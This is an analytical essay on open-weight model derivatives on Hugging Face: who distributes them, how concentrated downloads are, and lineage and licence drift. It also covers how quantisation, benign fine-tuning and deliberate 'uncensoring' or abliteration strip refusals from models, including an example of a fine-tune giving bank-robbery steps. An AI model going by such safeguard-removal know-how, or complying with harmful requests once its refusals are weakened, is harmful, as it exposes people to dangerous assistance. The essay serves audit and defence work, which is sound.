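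Lmstudio-community and a few other suppliers of quantised builds get far more downloads than the rest, even though making a build takes few resources. The reasons aren't clear from the download data, but the way people look for models suggests some likely ones.

Publishing a build quickly probably increases its downloads a great deal. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. When Tencent released its Hy3 model on 2 July 2026, official GGUF builds followed within eleven days, or about a quarter of that average, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). A volunteer with a prepared script can publish a build of a small model on the first day, when interest is high and few other builds exist. Early downloads then make the build look popular, which attracts more downloads.

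The range of formats matters because users need a file that fits their machine and software. Someone with a Mac may want an MLX build, made for Apple's machine-learning framework, while someone with a gaming card may want a 4-bit GGUF. Developers leave most of this work to others. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, gives a total of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. An account that covers every new model in every common format saves users from searching each time. Once its maker has automated the work, the next build requires little more than computing time and storage.

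The most important reason may be that applications suggest certain downloads by default. The three repackagers in Longpre and colleagues' study each supply models for particular software: lmstudio-community for LM Studio, comfy for ComfyUI and mlx-community for programs that use MLX. Defaults could also explain Unsloth's rank among the sources of derivatives. It publishes training notebooks as well as models, and a beginner who follows a notebook is likely to start from the copy of the model it loads.

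Reputation matters more here because the files are hard to check. Comparing two 4-bit builds properly takes hours of testing, which few people will do for a free download, so people tend to return to an uploader whose builds worked before. This is reasonable, but it favours accounts that are already well known. A newcomer with a better build would have to prove it, and most potential users would never see the proof.

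### Do derivatives decentralise power over AI?

People often present derivatives as a way of taking power over AI out of the hands of a few large developers. Hugging Face writes that capable small models shift "autonomy closer to the edge", away from central cloud providers, and Longpre and colleagues describe the spread of adapters as letting individuals take part in development. The full argument needs something like these premises:

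1. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it and publish the result without asking the developer.
2. Many independent people do so.
3. Users take up the versions that these people make.
4. Whoever makes a version controls something important about how it behaves.
5. The makers don't depend on a few developers for the things that matter most.

If all five hold, control over AI is spread among many people.

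The first premise is largely true in practice, because adapters and quantised builds are cheap to make and a licence can't physically stop anyone from making them.

There is also good evidence for the second premise. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. A hundred thousand Qwen derivatives also can't all come from a handful of firms. But the word "independent" needs some qualification, because AI agents now create part of the supply and one person with a script can publish hundreds of repositories in a week.

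People usually answer the third premise with two figures from the summer report. Only 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. These figures suggest that almost all published models are hardly used.

Those figures rule out the idea that millions of versions share the audience, but I don't think they settle the matter. Even 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 repositories. The downloads also come mostly from small models, many of them old. Models below 1 billion weights had 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and none of the 25 most downloaded dated from 2026. So the 99.2% mostly reflects search tools and other background software, and it would be much the same whether one person or a thousand controlled the chat models. A model with few downloads can also be important; for example, a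 clinic's own fine-tune might have ten downloads and handle every letter the clinic sends.

Shares by account are more informative. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the year to August 2025, the ten largest accounts had 53.4% of downloads. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

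The Herfindahl index, the sum of squared download shares, equals 1 if one account has all the downloads and 1/*n* if *n* accounts have equal shares. The ten largest accounts contribute 0.046. No other account had more than 2.2% of downloads, so the rest can add at most 0.010. The total is therefore between 0.046 and 0.057, the same as for 18 to 22 accounts of equal size. Downloads are much less concentrated than in the early years, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60%, but far more concentrated than they would be among thousands of equal suppliers. The comparison with the early years is rough, because those shares credit downloads to the base model's developer.

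The fourth premise is true of some intermediaries and much less true of others. A fine-tuner can change what a model refuses and how it argues, while a quantiser mostly tries to preserve the model's behaviour, and a good one nearly does so at 4 bits. With 16.4% of downloads, lmstudio-community influences which models people try first, at what precision and with which settings. It has little influence over those models' answers about history or medicine, which still come from the developer's training. Most of the repackagers' success is therefore weaker evidence for decentralisation than their raw share suggests. The adapters are better evidence, but they have a smaller share, and many only change the style of a picture.

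The fifth premise is the weakest part of the argument. More than 170,000 derivatives are built on Qwen, which comes from a single developer, Alibaba, and they inherit much of what its training data contained and left out. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that in December 2025 Qwen had more downloads than all the other organisations it tracked combined, and was still the most fine-tuned. Even the American companies that released very large models in 2026 mostly started from Chinese ones. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, existing derivatives would still work, but none of their makers could train a successor to Qwen.

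Builders can move to another base model, and they have done so before. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their early lead within a few years. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open language models, find that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. A developer that knows its users can leave has less power over them than its share implies, so a count of Qwen derivatives doesn't show that Alibaba controls them. But builders can only move to a base that someone else has paid to train, and there are few of those at the largest sizes. Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration began to rise again in 2025, after falling for several years.

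The parties differ in how hard they would be to replace. If lmstudio-community disappeared, someone else could remake its most popular builds within days from the developers' own files, and LM Studio could change its links. Replacing a popular fine-tuner would take longer, since others might not have the training examples, but the cost would usually be modest. Replacing Alibaba would take another organisation with the computing power, data and staff to train a whole family of models, and the willingness to give them away. Derivatives have made it possible for a very wide range of people to modify models, while much of the distribution is controlled by a small group of repackagers whose position is easy to challenge. The few organisations that train base models still decide what the next generation of them can do.

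## Whether a derivative still behaves like the model that was tested

Suppose a company wants to use a 4-bit build of a chat model in a tutoring app. According to the developer's safety report, the original model refused 98% of harmful requests. According to the quantiser's page, the build scores within a point of the original on mathematics and general knowledge. The company concludes that the build will also refuse about 98% of harmful requests, and releases the app without testing the build.

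That conclusion assumes that a copy nearly as capable as the original will also behave like it in other ways. The developer's tests don't support this assumption, because they covered only the original. The quantiser's benchmarks don't either, because they measure whether a model answers correctly, not what it refuses to do. Rounding or further training could weaken a model's refusals without affecting its ability to do algebra.

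*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises the general objection that developers test one specific version of a model, so a model that passed may have derivatives that would have failed, and nothing requires anyone to check them before use. How often a derivative would fail where the original passed depends on what the intermediary did to the model.

### Refusals in quantised builds

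*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests the company's shortcut directly. It covers six models from four families, none much larger than 7 billion weights. Its 51 rows, each for one model in one format, include six baselines, 34 GGUF builds, and 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Each baseline was the 16-bit original or, failing that, the most precise version available.

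Each row has scores for quality, such as how closely replies match reference answers, and for safety, including how often the model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar calls a row "hidden-danger" if quality stays within two percentage points of the baseline, or improves, while refusals fall by at least ten points. Someone who checked only quality would approve such a build.

Nine rows met this definition, with refusal losses of about 12 to 68 points. A tenth missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than two points.

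| Format | Builds tested | Hidden-danger builds | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is lower than the headline figures of 12 to 68 points because it uses an AI judge's labels, while those figures come from the study's direct refusal score. The two can disagree badly, and for one build pattern matching and the judge differed by 65 points on the refusal rate. The main result seems more reliable than this gap suggests, since a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and all ten rows stayed in the same category.

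The quality scores are a weaker part of the study. The GPTQ build of the smallest Llama model refused 68 points less often, while its main quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model by that much, so the higher score probably reflected a change in wording. A quantiser who ran proper reasoning benchmarks might have noticed something wrong. But many quantisers publish no measurements of their own, and even this crude screen would be an improvement for them.

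Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that needed less testing. Builds that had stopped refusing some requests tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on those openings flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 tested. Kadadekar set the score's weights and cut-offs using the same builds, so it may do worse on new models. Measurements of the models' internal activity did not identify the dangerous builds.

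### Telling a real change from noise

A fall of 60 points is obvious, but smaller changes are harder to measure because almost any disturbance to a model changes some of its answers. Kaya, whose comparison of formats appeared earlier, designed a study to address this problem, using three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

The study gave the same prompts to the original and to each build. If *b* is the number of prompts on which only the build complied, *c* the number on which only the original did, and *n* the total, then

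shift = (*b* − *c*)/*n*  and  churn = (*b* + *c*)/*n*

The shift is the change in the compliance rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose outcome changes. A build can have a lot of churn and no shift if equal numbers of answers change in each direction.

The 8-bit builds show how many answers can change after a nearly harmless modification. An 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave the original's replies almost exactly the same probabilities as the original did, but only 8% of its own replies matched the original's word for word. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of 562 prompts, or about 54. Roughly 29 of these moved towards compliance and 25 away from it, a net shift of 0.7 points. Without this comparison, an auditor who found 54 changed labels in a 4-bit build might well attribute all of them to the rounding.

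In one setting, the test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and recorded whether the model continued it. The compliance rate was 18.0% for the original Qwen2.5-3B and 24.2% for its default 4-bit build. The build complied on 68 prompts where the original did not, while the reverse happened on 33. Based on human labels, the rise was 19.4 points, but with a range of 6 to 33 points, and the study's author was the only labeller.

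The second setting used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and left the model to start its own reply. Here Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding. The 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the innocent requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

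Kaya tested whether any equally large change to the weights would have had the same effect by building models with fake rounding errors. Kaya either shuffled the real errors (the differences between the quantised and original weights) or replaced them with random noise of equal size. Across six such models, the average shift was 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, both indistinguishable from zero. Adding half the real error to the original weights made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, and adding twice the error moved both models further in the same direction. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding rather than its size.

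The pattern varies with the quantiser. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model. The Q4_K_M result agrees with Kadadekar's figures and is mildly reassuring because so many people use that format, but Kadadekar's full protocol still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds.

### Why audits of quantised builds disagree

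Studies have variously found that quantisation weakens refusals, strengthens them or has no effect on them. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantised variants and found that no method was consistently safest. If each build has its own rounding pattern, as Kaya found, careful audits of two builds of the same model can reach opposite results.

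Differences in method also make results hard to compare. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama 2 as complying with 42.4% of harmful requests, against 0.3% for the original. But the AWQ figure comes from a test that varied the sampling settings to provoke harmful replies, and under those settings the original complied with 18% to 30%. When both are compared at the same setting, rounding added between 4.5 and 17.3 percentage points, which is still a real loss but much smaller than the listed figures suggest. Some of the other methods in the comparison also train the model on new examples, so their results mix the effects of rounding and fine-tuning.

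The language of the test also matters. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that the damage from quantisation was especially marked outside English. Most audits, including those by Kadadekar and Kaya, use only English prompts.

Both of those studies also used small models, which lose more capability at 4 bits than large ones do and may also lose more of their refusals. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods. A good 4-bit build of a model with 27 billion weights might therefore keep its refusals better than these results suggest, but this would need testing.

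### Quantising without losing refusals

Ordinary quantisers try to keep a build's outputs close to the original's, and give refusals no special weight. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim. Their method adjusts the model before rounding so as to minimise

*L* = *D*(chat model, build) − *α* · *D*(pre-trained model, build)

*D* measures how much two models' token probabilities differ, and the pre-trained model is the version before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse. Minimising *L* pulls the build towards the finished chat model and pushes it away from the pre-trained one. The push uses only the tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models disagree most, and *α* (0.75 in the main tests) sets its strength.

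The tests rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the rounding in most home builds. The original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights scored 62.6% on a safety benchmark. The version rounded with the best ordinary method scored 57.5%, and the version rounded with the new method scored 60.1%. On Qwen2, the new method beat the best ordinary one by only 0.3 points. The benchmark measures accuracy on questions about safety, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. The new method took slightly longer, at 26 minutes instead of 22 for a 7-billion-weight model on one data-centre card.

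Chen and colleagues repair a build after quantising it. They collect replies from the original and from the build, train the build to prefer the original's, and restrict the changes to the weights that matter most for safety. For a 4-bit Llama 2, this cut compliance with harmful requests from about 42% to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours of graphics-card time. At 2 bits, the rate after repair was still 12.4%. Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the weights most critical for safety and fairness at 16 bits and round the rest, which avoids retraining.

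All of this work used models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Someone quantising a model can probably preserve its refusals with modest extra effort, but a typical download page doesn't show whether anyone tried.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and its side effects on refusals can be much larger than those of rounding. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using training data that contained nothing harmful. Of these, 84 complied with harmful requests at least ten percentage points more often than the model they came from.

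The table shows the LoRA fine-tunes of seven of the models. Each model had three runs per dataset, each with a different random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things.

| Training data | Fine-tunes with weakened refusals | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
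| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA, medical questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training. After short LoRA runs on 1,600 examples of general or programming instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it complied with 54% to 84%. Before training it refused to help plan a bank robbery, and afterwards it offered numbered steps.

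Fine-tuning only on mathematics doesn't reliably preserve a model's refusals. Training on GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, the one exception in the table. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that Cao and colleagues found almost unaffected by it. Conversely, clean Alpaca data, the worst in the table, left Llama 2 with a harmful score of only 3% in *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026). Details of the training and tests probably explain some of these differences.

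Chance also affects safety. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed, with the same model and data, shifted harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a higher temperature made Llama-based models more harmful on average. It also tested the effect of training without new material by fine-tuning models on answers they had written themselves. Safety then fell only slightly, so the new content or its format seems to cause most of the safety loss from fine-tuning.

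Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tune. The probe worked as well as before at the end of the user's request in all 138 fine-tunes. But at the last token before the reply begins, its ability to separate the two kinds of request fell to 38% of the original level in the typical fine-tune with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The drop was larger in fine-tunes whose compliance had risen more.

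The models apparently still represented requests as harmful, but that information led to refusals less reliably. This is only part of an explanation, because a probe can detect information inside a model that the model doesn't use. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar account, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing. That would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover.

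Tan and colleagues explained the damage differently, finding that fine-tuning made harmful and harmless requests harder to distinguish in the model's internal representations. However, they averaged over all the tokens in a request, and some of their training sets included malicious examples. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the probe result, which came from a single token position after training on harmless data.

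Their repair pushes the model's internal numbers for harmful requests away from those for harmless ones while rounding a fine-tuned model to 8 bits. Across five training sets, in which between none and a fifth of the examples were malicious, the average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than a point. The process took 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one gaming graphics card. A quantised build can therefore refuse more harmful requests than the fine-tuned model it came from, if its maker chooses to add this step.

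The fine-tunes that people download may differ from those made in a laboratory. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines published fine-tunes of two small models, nine of one and five of the other. The sample favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some unsafe ones, so it can't show how common the problem is on the hub. Nobody seems to have tested a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes.

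### Derivatives advertised as uncensored

People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, and many publish the results openly, with words such as "uncensored" in the name. Others can hide a fault that appears only once someone quantises the model.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, provides the best published count. It found 12,360 repositories for uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, of which 178 were datasets. The other 12,182 were 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 quantised or converted copies of them, and 547 merges. Together, these made up at most about 0.6% of the more than two million models on the hub at the time. New originals rose from roughly 89 a month to 338 a month after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*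 (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, similarly reports more than 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

The total could be too high or too low. 10a Labs searched by keyword, so it missed models not labelled with its search terms. It also missed models on other hubs. An AI model then sorted the results, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

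There is no comparable figure for downloads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which would come to about 179 million. But their list includes plain early models such as GPT-J, which had few safeguards to remove, and popular models like these could account for much of the total. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that the top 5% of providers had over 60% of downloads across 8,608 repositories, and noted that some repositories hide their counts.

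The label "uncensored" is usually accurate. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 representative modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. How people use these models is harder to establish, because most run them privately. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. 10a Labs classified a quarter of 1,643 applications built around such models as explicitly malicious, although an application on a public site may have no users. The models also have legitimate uses, and people interviewed by WYSU mentioned cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement.

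### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that knows its safeguards may not last can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how it trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much.

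Unlike a refusal rate, a result like this carries over to derivatives. If the most dangerous version that a well-equipped team can make is acceptable, then a hobbyist's 4-bit build or an ordinary fine-tune should be too, regardless of which requests it refuses.

The argument depends on no outsider doing better than the developer's team. An outsider might have better data or a training method that did not exist at release, and could combine the model with other models and tools. OpenAI's test also covered only two fields. It left out fraud, harassment and bad advice to vulnerable people, where a model can do harm without rare knowledge and refusals matter more. The result applies to only one model, and open models have become far more capable since 2025, so each new one needs its own test. WYSU notes that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government,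 recommends that developers evaluate the potential for harm before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching it to withhold that knowledge. WYSU describes early research in which filtering out material about making biological weapons reduced how often a model gave potentially harmful information.

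*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without texts related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had.

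Filtering hazardous material out of training data suits open models because neither quantisation nor fine-tuning on customer-service conversations can restore knowledge that a model never had. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing lost refusals, warns that a lower refusal rate after harmless training doesn't show that a model has learned anything hazardous. Losing refusals on a hazardous subject would matter less if that subject had been filtered out of the model's training data.

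But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works only where harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. A developer can drop a narrow set of biology papers, but removing what helps an attacker break into computers would mean removing much of what makes a model good at programming. Only the developer can filter the data, because it has to be done before the expensive part of training.

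### What a fair check would measure

*Safety Direction Adapter* gives three options to an organisation that wants to use someone else's fine-tune: deploy it, block it or patch it. The organisation often has to choose without knowing exactly how the maker trained it. A fair check would compare the exact file with the original model, on the same prompts and in the software that users will run. As with hosted models, a wrong template or setting can change the answers even when the weights are right.

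It would need to measure at least:

- how often each version complies with harmful requests, both plain and disguised
- how often each refuses innocent requests that merely sound harmful
- how well each does the job that users want it for
- how much the results change with an 8-bit build, or with another seed if the derivative is a fine-tune
- whether the differences hold in the languages that users will write in

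Counting refusals of innocent requests matters because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. Without that count, the 4-bit Llama in Kaya's study would have looked safer than the original model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open models, recommends measuring these refusals together with harmful compliance. It also found that estimates of harmful compliance depend heavily on the judge when a reply is borderline, which is a reason to use several judges and have a person read a sample.

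The number of prompts sets how small a change the check can detect. For a paired test, the margin of error on the shift is roughly

1.96 × √(churn/*n*)

With churn of 17% and 400 prompts, about what Kaya had for Llama, the margin of error on a change in the refusal rate is 4 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many prompts, or 1,600. At the same churn, a publisher who tests 50 prompts and reports that refusals did not fall could have missed a change of 11 points.

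### Who could afford it

Almost anyone could run this check on a small model. Kadadekar, an independent researcher with no outside funding, tested 51 versions. A good desktop machine can run a 4-bit build of a fairly large model at 60 tokens per second, which would produce 1,600 replies of 128 tokens in just under an hour. Reasoning models would take longer because they write far more than that before they answer. *SafeTune* is free for research and audits, but commercial users need a separate licence.

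Running the original is the harder part of the comparison, because many users of 4-bit builds don't have a machine with enough memory for it. Developers could help by publishing whether the original complied with each prompt in a fixed set. A quantiser would then only need to run the quantised build. The developer could withhold any harmful replies, as Kaya did by publishing the labels without the text.

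Intermediaries that convert dozens of models a week can't have a person read replies from each one, but they could add an automatic refusal test to the script that makes the files. Nearly all intermediaries are unable to test for dangerous knowledge in biology, because it takes specialists and careful handling of the material. That work falls to developers, and perhaps to government institutes and a few well-funded laboratories.

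### When a copy may cite the developer's report

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document for open models. The safety properties it states would apply only to one release and checkpoint, and anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version would have to update or replace the document with new evaluations. Leaving aside any legal duty to test, this is a sensible default for fine-tunes, but the evidence supports a more graded requirement for other derivatives.

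| Derivative | What the developer's refusal tests show | What its publisher should add |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy of the files | How the copy behaves under the same settings | The template, settings and software that users will get |
| 8-bit build | Probably how the build behaves | A short paired test |
| Build at 4 bits or fewer | How the original behaves | A paired test of the exact file |
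| Adapter, fine-tune or merge | How the base model behaves | New tests of harmful compliance, innocent refusals and the intended use |

The evidence for the second row is thin. In Kaya's study, no 8-bit build changed a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, but that result covers only three small models. If a developer tested and released only 4-bit weights, those weights count as the original, and a smaller build made from them belongs in the third row.

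Worst-case tests and data filtering apply to more derivatives. The publisher of a 4-bit build can reasonably cite them as limits on the build's knowledge, because rounding doesn't add any. A fine-tuner can cite them only if the new training data doesn't cover the subject that was tested or filtered. Someone who trained a filtered model on virology papers would have to test it again.

The company could truthfully write that the developer measured a 98% refusal rate on the original model. It would have to test the 4-bit build with the tutoring app's own instructions and settings before claiming the same rate for the app.

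## Lineage and licences: what a file descends from and what terms it carries

The tutoring company can test its 4-bit build, but it also has to know which model the build came from to tell whose safety report to read and whose licence to follow. A model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived only if someone took another model's weights and then trained, quantised or merged them. Reusing an architecture or its code isn't enough. On this definition, a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not a descendant either, because it inherits behaviour but no weights.

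### Four claims about one file

Suppose a volunteer uploads a GGUF file labelled as a 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B. A user might want to know who published it, whether anyone has altered it since, which model it came from and what the volunteer did to that model. Evidence about one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the whole contents of a file. Changing a single bit produces a completely different number, so if the user's checksum matches the one the volunteer published, the file arrived intact. The match doesn't show that the volunteer started from Qwen3.8-27B rather than an uncensored fine-tune of it. The user can't check this against Alibaba's checksums, because quantising changes the file.

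To sign a file digitally, a publisher combines the file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the resulting signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the file is correctly labelled.

The "base model" label on Hugging Face is a line of metadata that the uploader fills in. It names a parent model and can give the type of change, such as fine-tuning or quantisation.

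A bill of materials is a structured list of everything that went into a product. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) report in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that the makers of SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, are extending them to cover models and datasets. They point out that such formats specify what to record but rely on someone having the information.

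| Evidence | Who published it | Whether it is unaltered | What it was made from | How it was changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | No | Yes, against a trusted reference | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, if the user knows whose key it is | Yes, since the signing | No | No |
| "Base model" label | No | No | Only the uploader's word | Only the uploader's word, and only the general type |
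| Bill of materials | Only its compiler's word | Only if it includes checksums | Only its compiler's word | Only its compiler's word |

Signing a bill of materials would show who made its claims, which is useful in a dispute, but not whether they are true. Some quantisers publish a recipe detailed enough to repeat, which is better evidence. If someone else follows it and gets a file with the same checksum, that confirms both the parent model and the change made to it. This can work for simple rounding but rarely works for fine-tuning, because two training runs seldom give identical weights.

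### Family trees from 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees for the whole of Hugging Face, which then had 1.86 million models. They collected each model's metadata through the hub's API and drew a link to the model from each parent its uploader had tagged. Linked models form a family. To measure the trees' depth, they kept only the first listed parent of each merge.

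Many model families are broad and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised builds and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Some models in other families, however, were nearly 40 generations from the start of their tree.

The licence changed on 14.98% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its child. If every link had that chance of a change, independently of the others, 44% of models five generations down would have kept the original licence throughout. Real changes cluster in particular families, so this figure is a rough guide.

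The researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. The order begins with the terms for Google's Gemma and several of Meta's Llama models, while Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences come much later. When a child of a model under Gemma's terms had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use. A later abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes the drift as often violating the parent's terms. That seems likely for these relabelled Gemma derivatives, but metadata alone can't show it, since a publisher might have included the right terms in the files or had separate permission.

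On average, a derivative's model card (the page that describes a model) was also about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", which fine-tuning software inserts. A short card would do little harm if readers could rely on the parent's, but they need a correct label to find it.

### How much lineage is undeclared

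Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on the hub in August 2025 declared a base model. The other roughly 1.35 million include original models, abandoned experiments and undeclared derivatives.

An earlier study, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), covers more than 800,000 models. About 60% had no model card or a card with no useful information about ancestry. Many of the remaining cards named only the original base model and skipped the generations in between. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

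Missing parent labels distort studies that rely on this data. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) found that about 60% of the models in the 1.86-million-model dataset that handle both images and text had no recorded parent. Cebrian treats them as founders of new families, but some may be unlabelled derivatives. A model can also have descendants without being original. Cebrian's list of leading "founders" includes both Google's Gemma 3 4B and Unsloth's 4-bit build of it.

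*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues for mapping the missing links between models, partly because a model implicitly inherits the training data of its ancestors. If a court ordered a developer to stop using a dataset, for example, people would need the map to find the affected derivatives.

### Inferring descent from the weights

An investigator who has the weights of two models can compare them for signs that one descends from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so parent and child are much closer together than two models trained separately. But the distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* therefore adds a directional score that changes as fine-tuning proceeds. Of the layer types tested, only dense layers gave a score that moved almost steadily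 in one direction.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a test for disputes, in which a trusted authority decides whether model *C* is a fine-tune of model *P*:

1. The authority obtains the weights of both models, *θ*_P and *θ*_C, and the values *θ*₀ from which *P*'s training began.
2. It builds a third model with weights *θ*_Δ = *θ*₀ + *θ*_P − *θ*_C, which is meant to hold what *C* lost or altered during fine-tuning.
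3. It gives all three models the same test inputs and converts the responses of each into a list of numbers, *K*.
4. It checks how closely *K*(*P*) matches *K*(*C*) + *K*(Δ).
5. It accepts the claim of descent if the similarity reaches a threshold, *T*.

Shang and colleagues report that the test works for image classifiers, image generators and language models. But they prove only that a true child must satisfy the equation in step 4. A model that fails is therefore not a child, but the proof doesn't rule out an unrelated model passing.

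If a model's output were just its weights times its input, *θ*_C would cancel out when the authority added the two models in step 4, and the sum would be the same for every *C*, related or not. The test must therefore depend on real networks being non-linear, so that subtracting an unrelated model's weights leaves a network whose answers make no sense.

Several kinds of derivative are hard for this method:

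- **Merges.** The equation has one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of most descent tests, which pick a single winner. It proposes returning a set of ancestors that should contain all the true ones at a chosen confidence level.
- **Changed architectures.** The subtraction needs matrices of the same shape, so adding layers or changing their width can break it.
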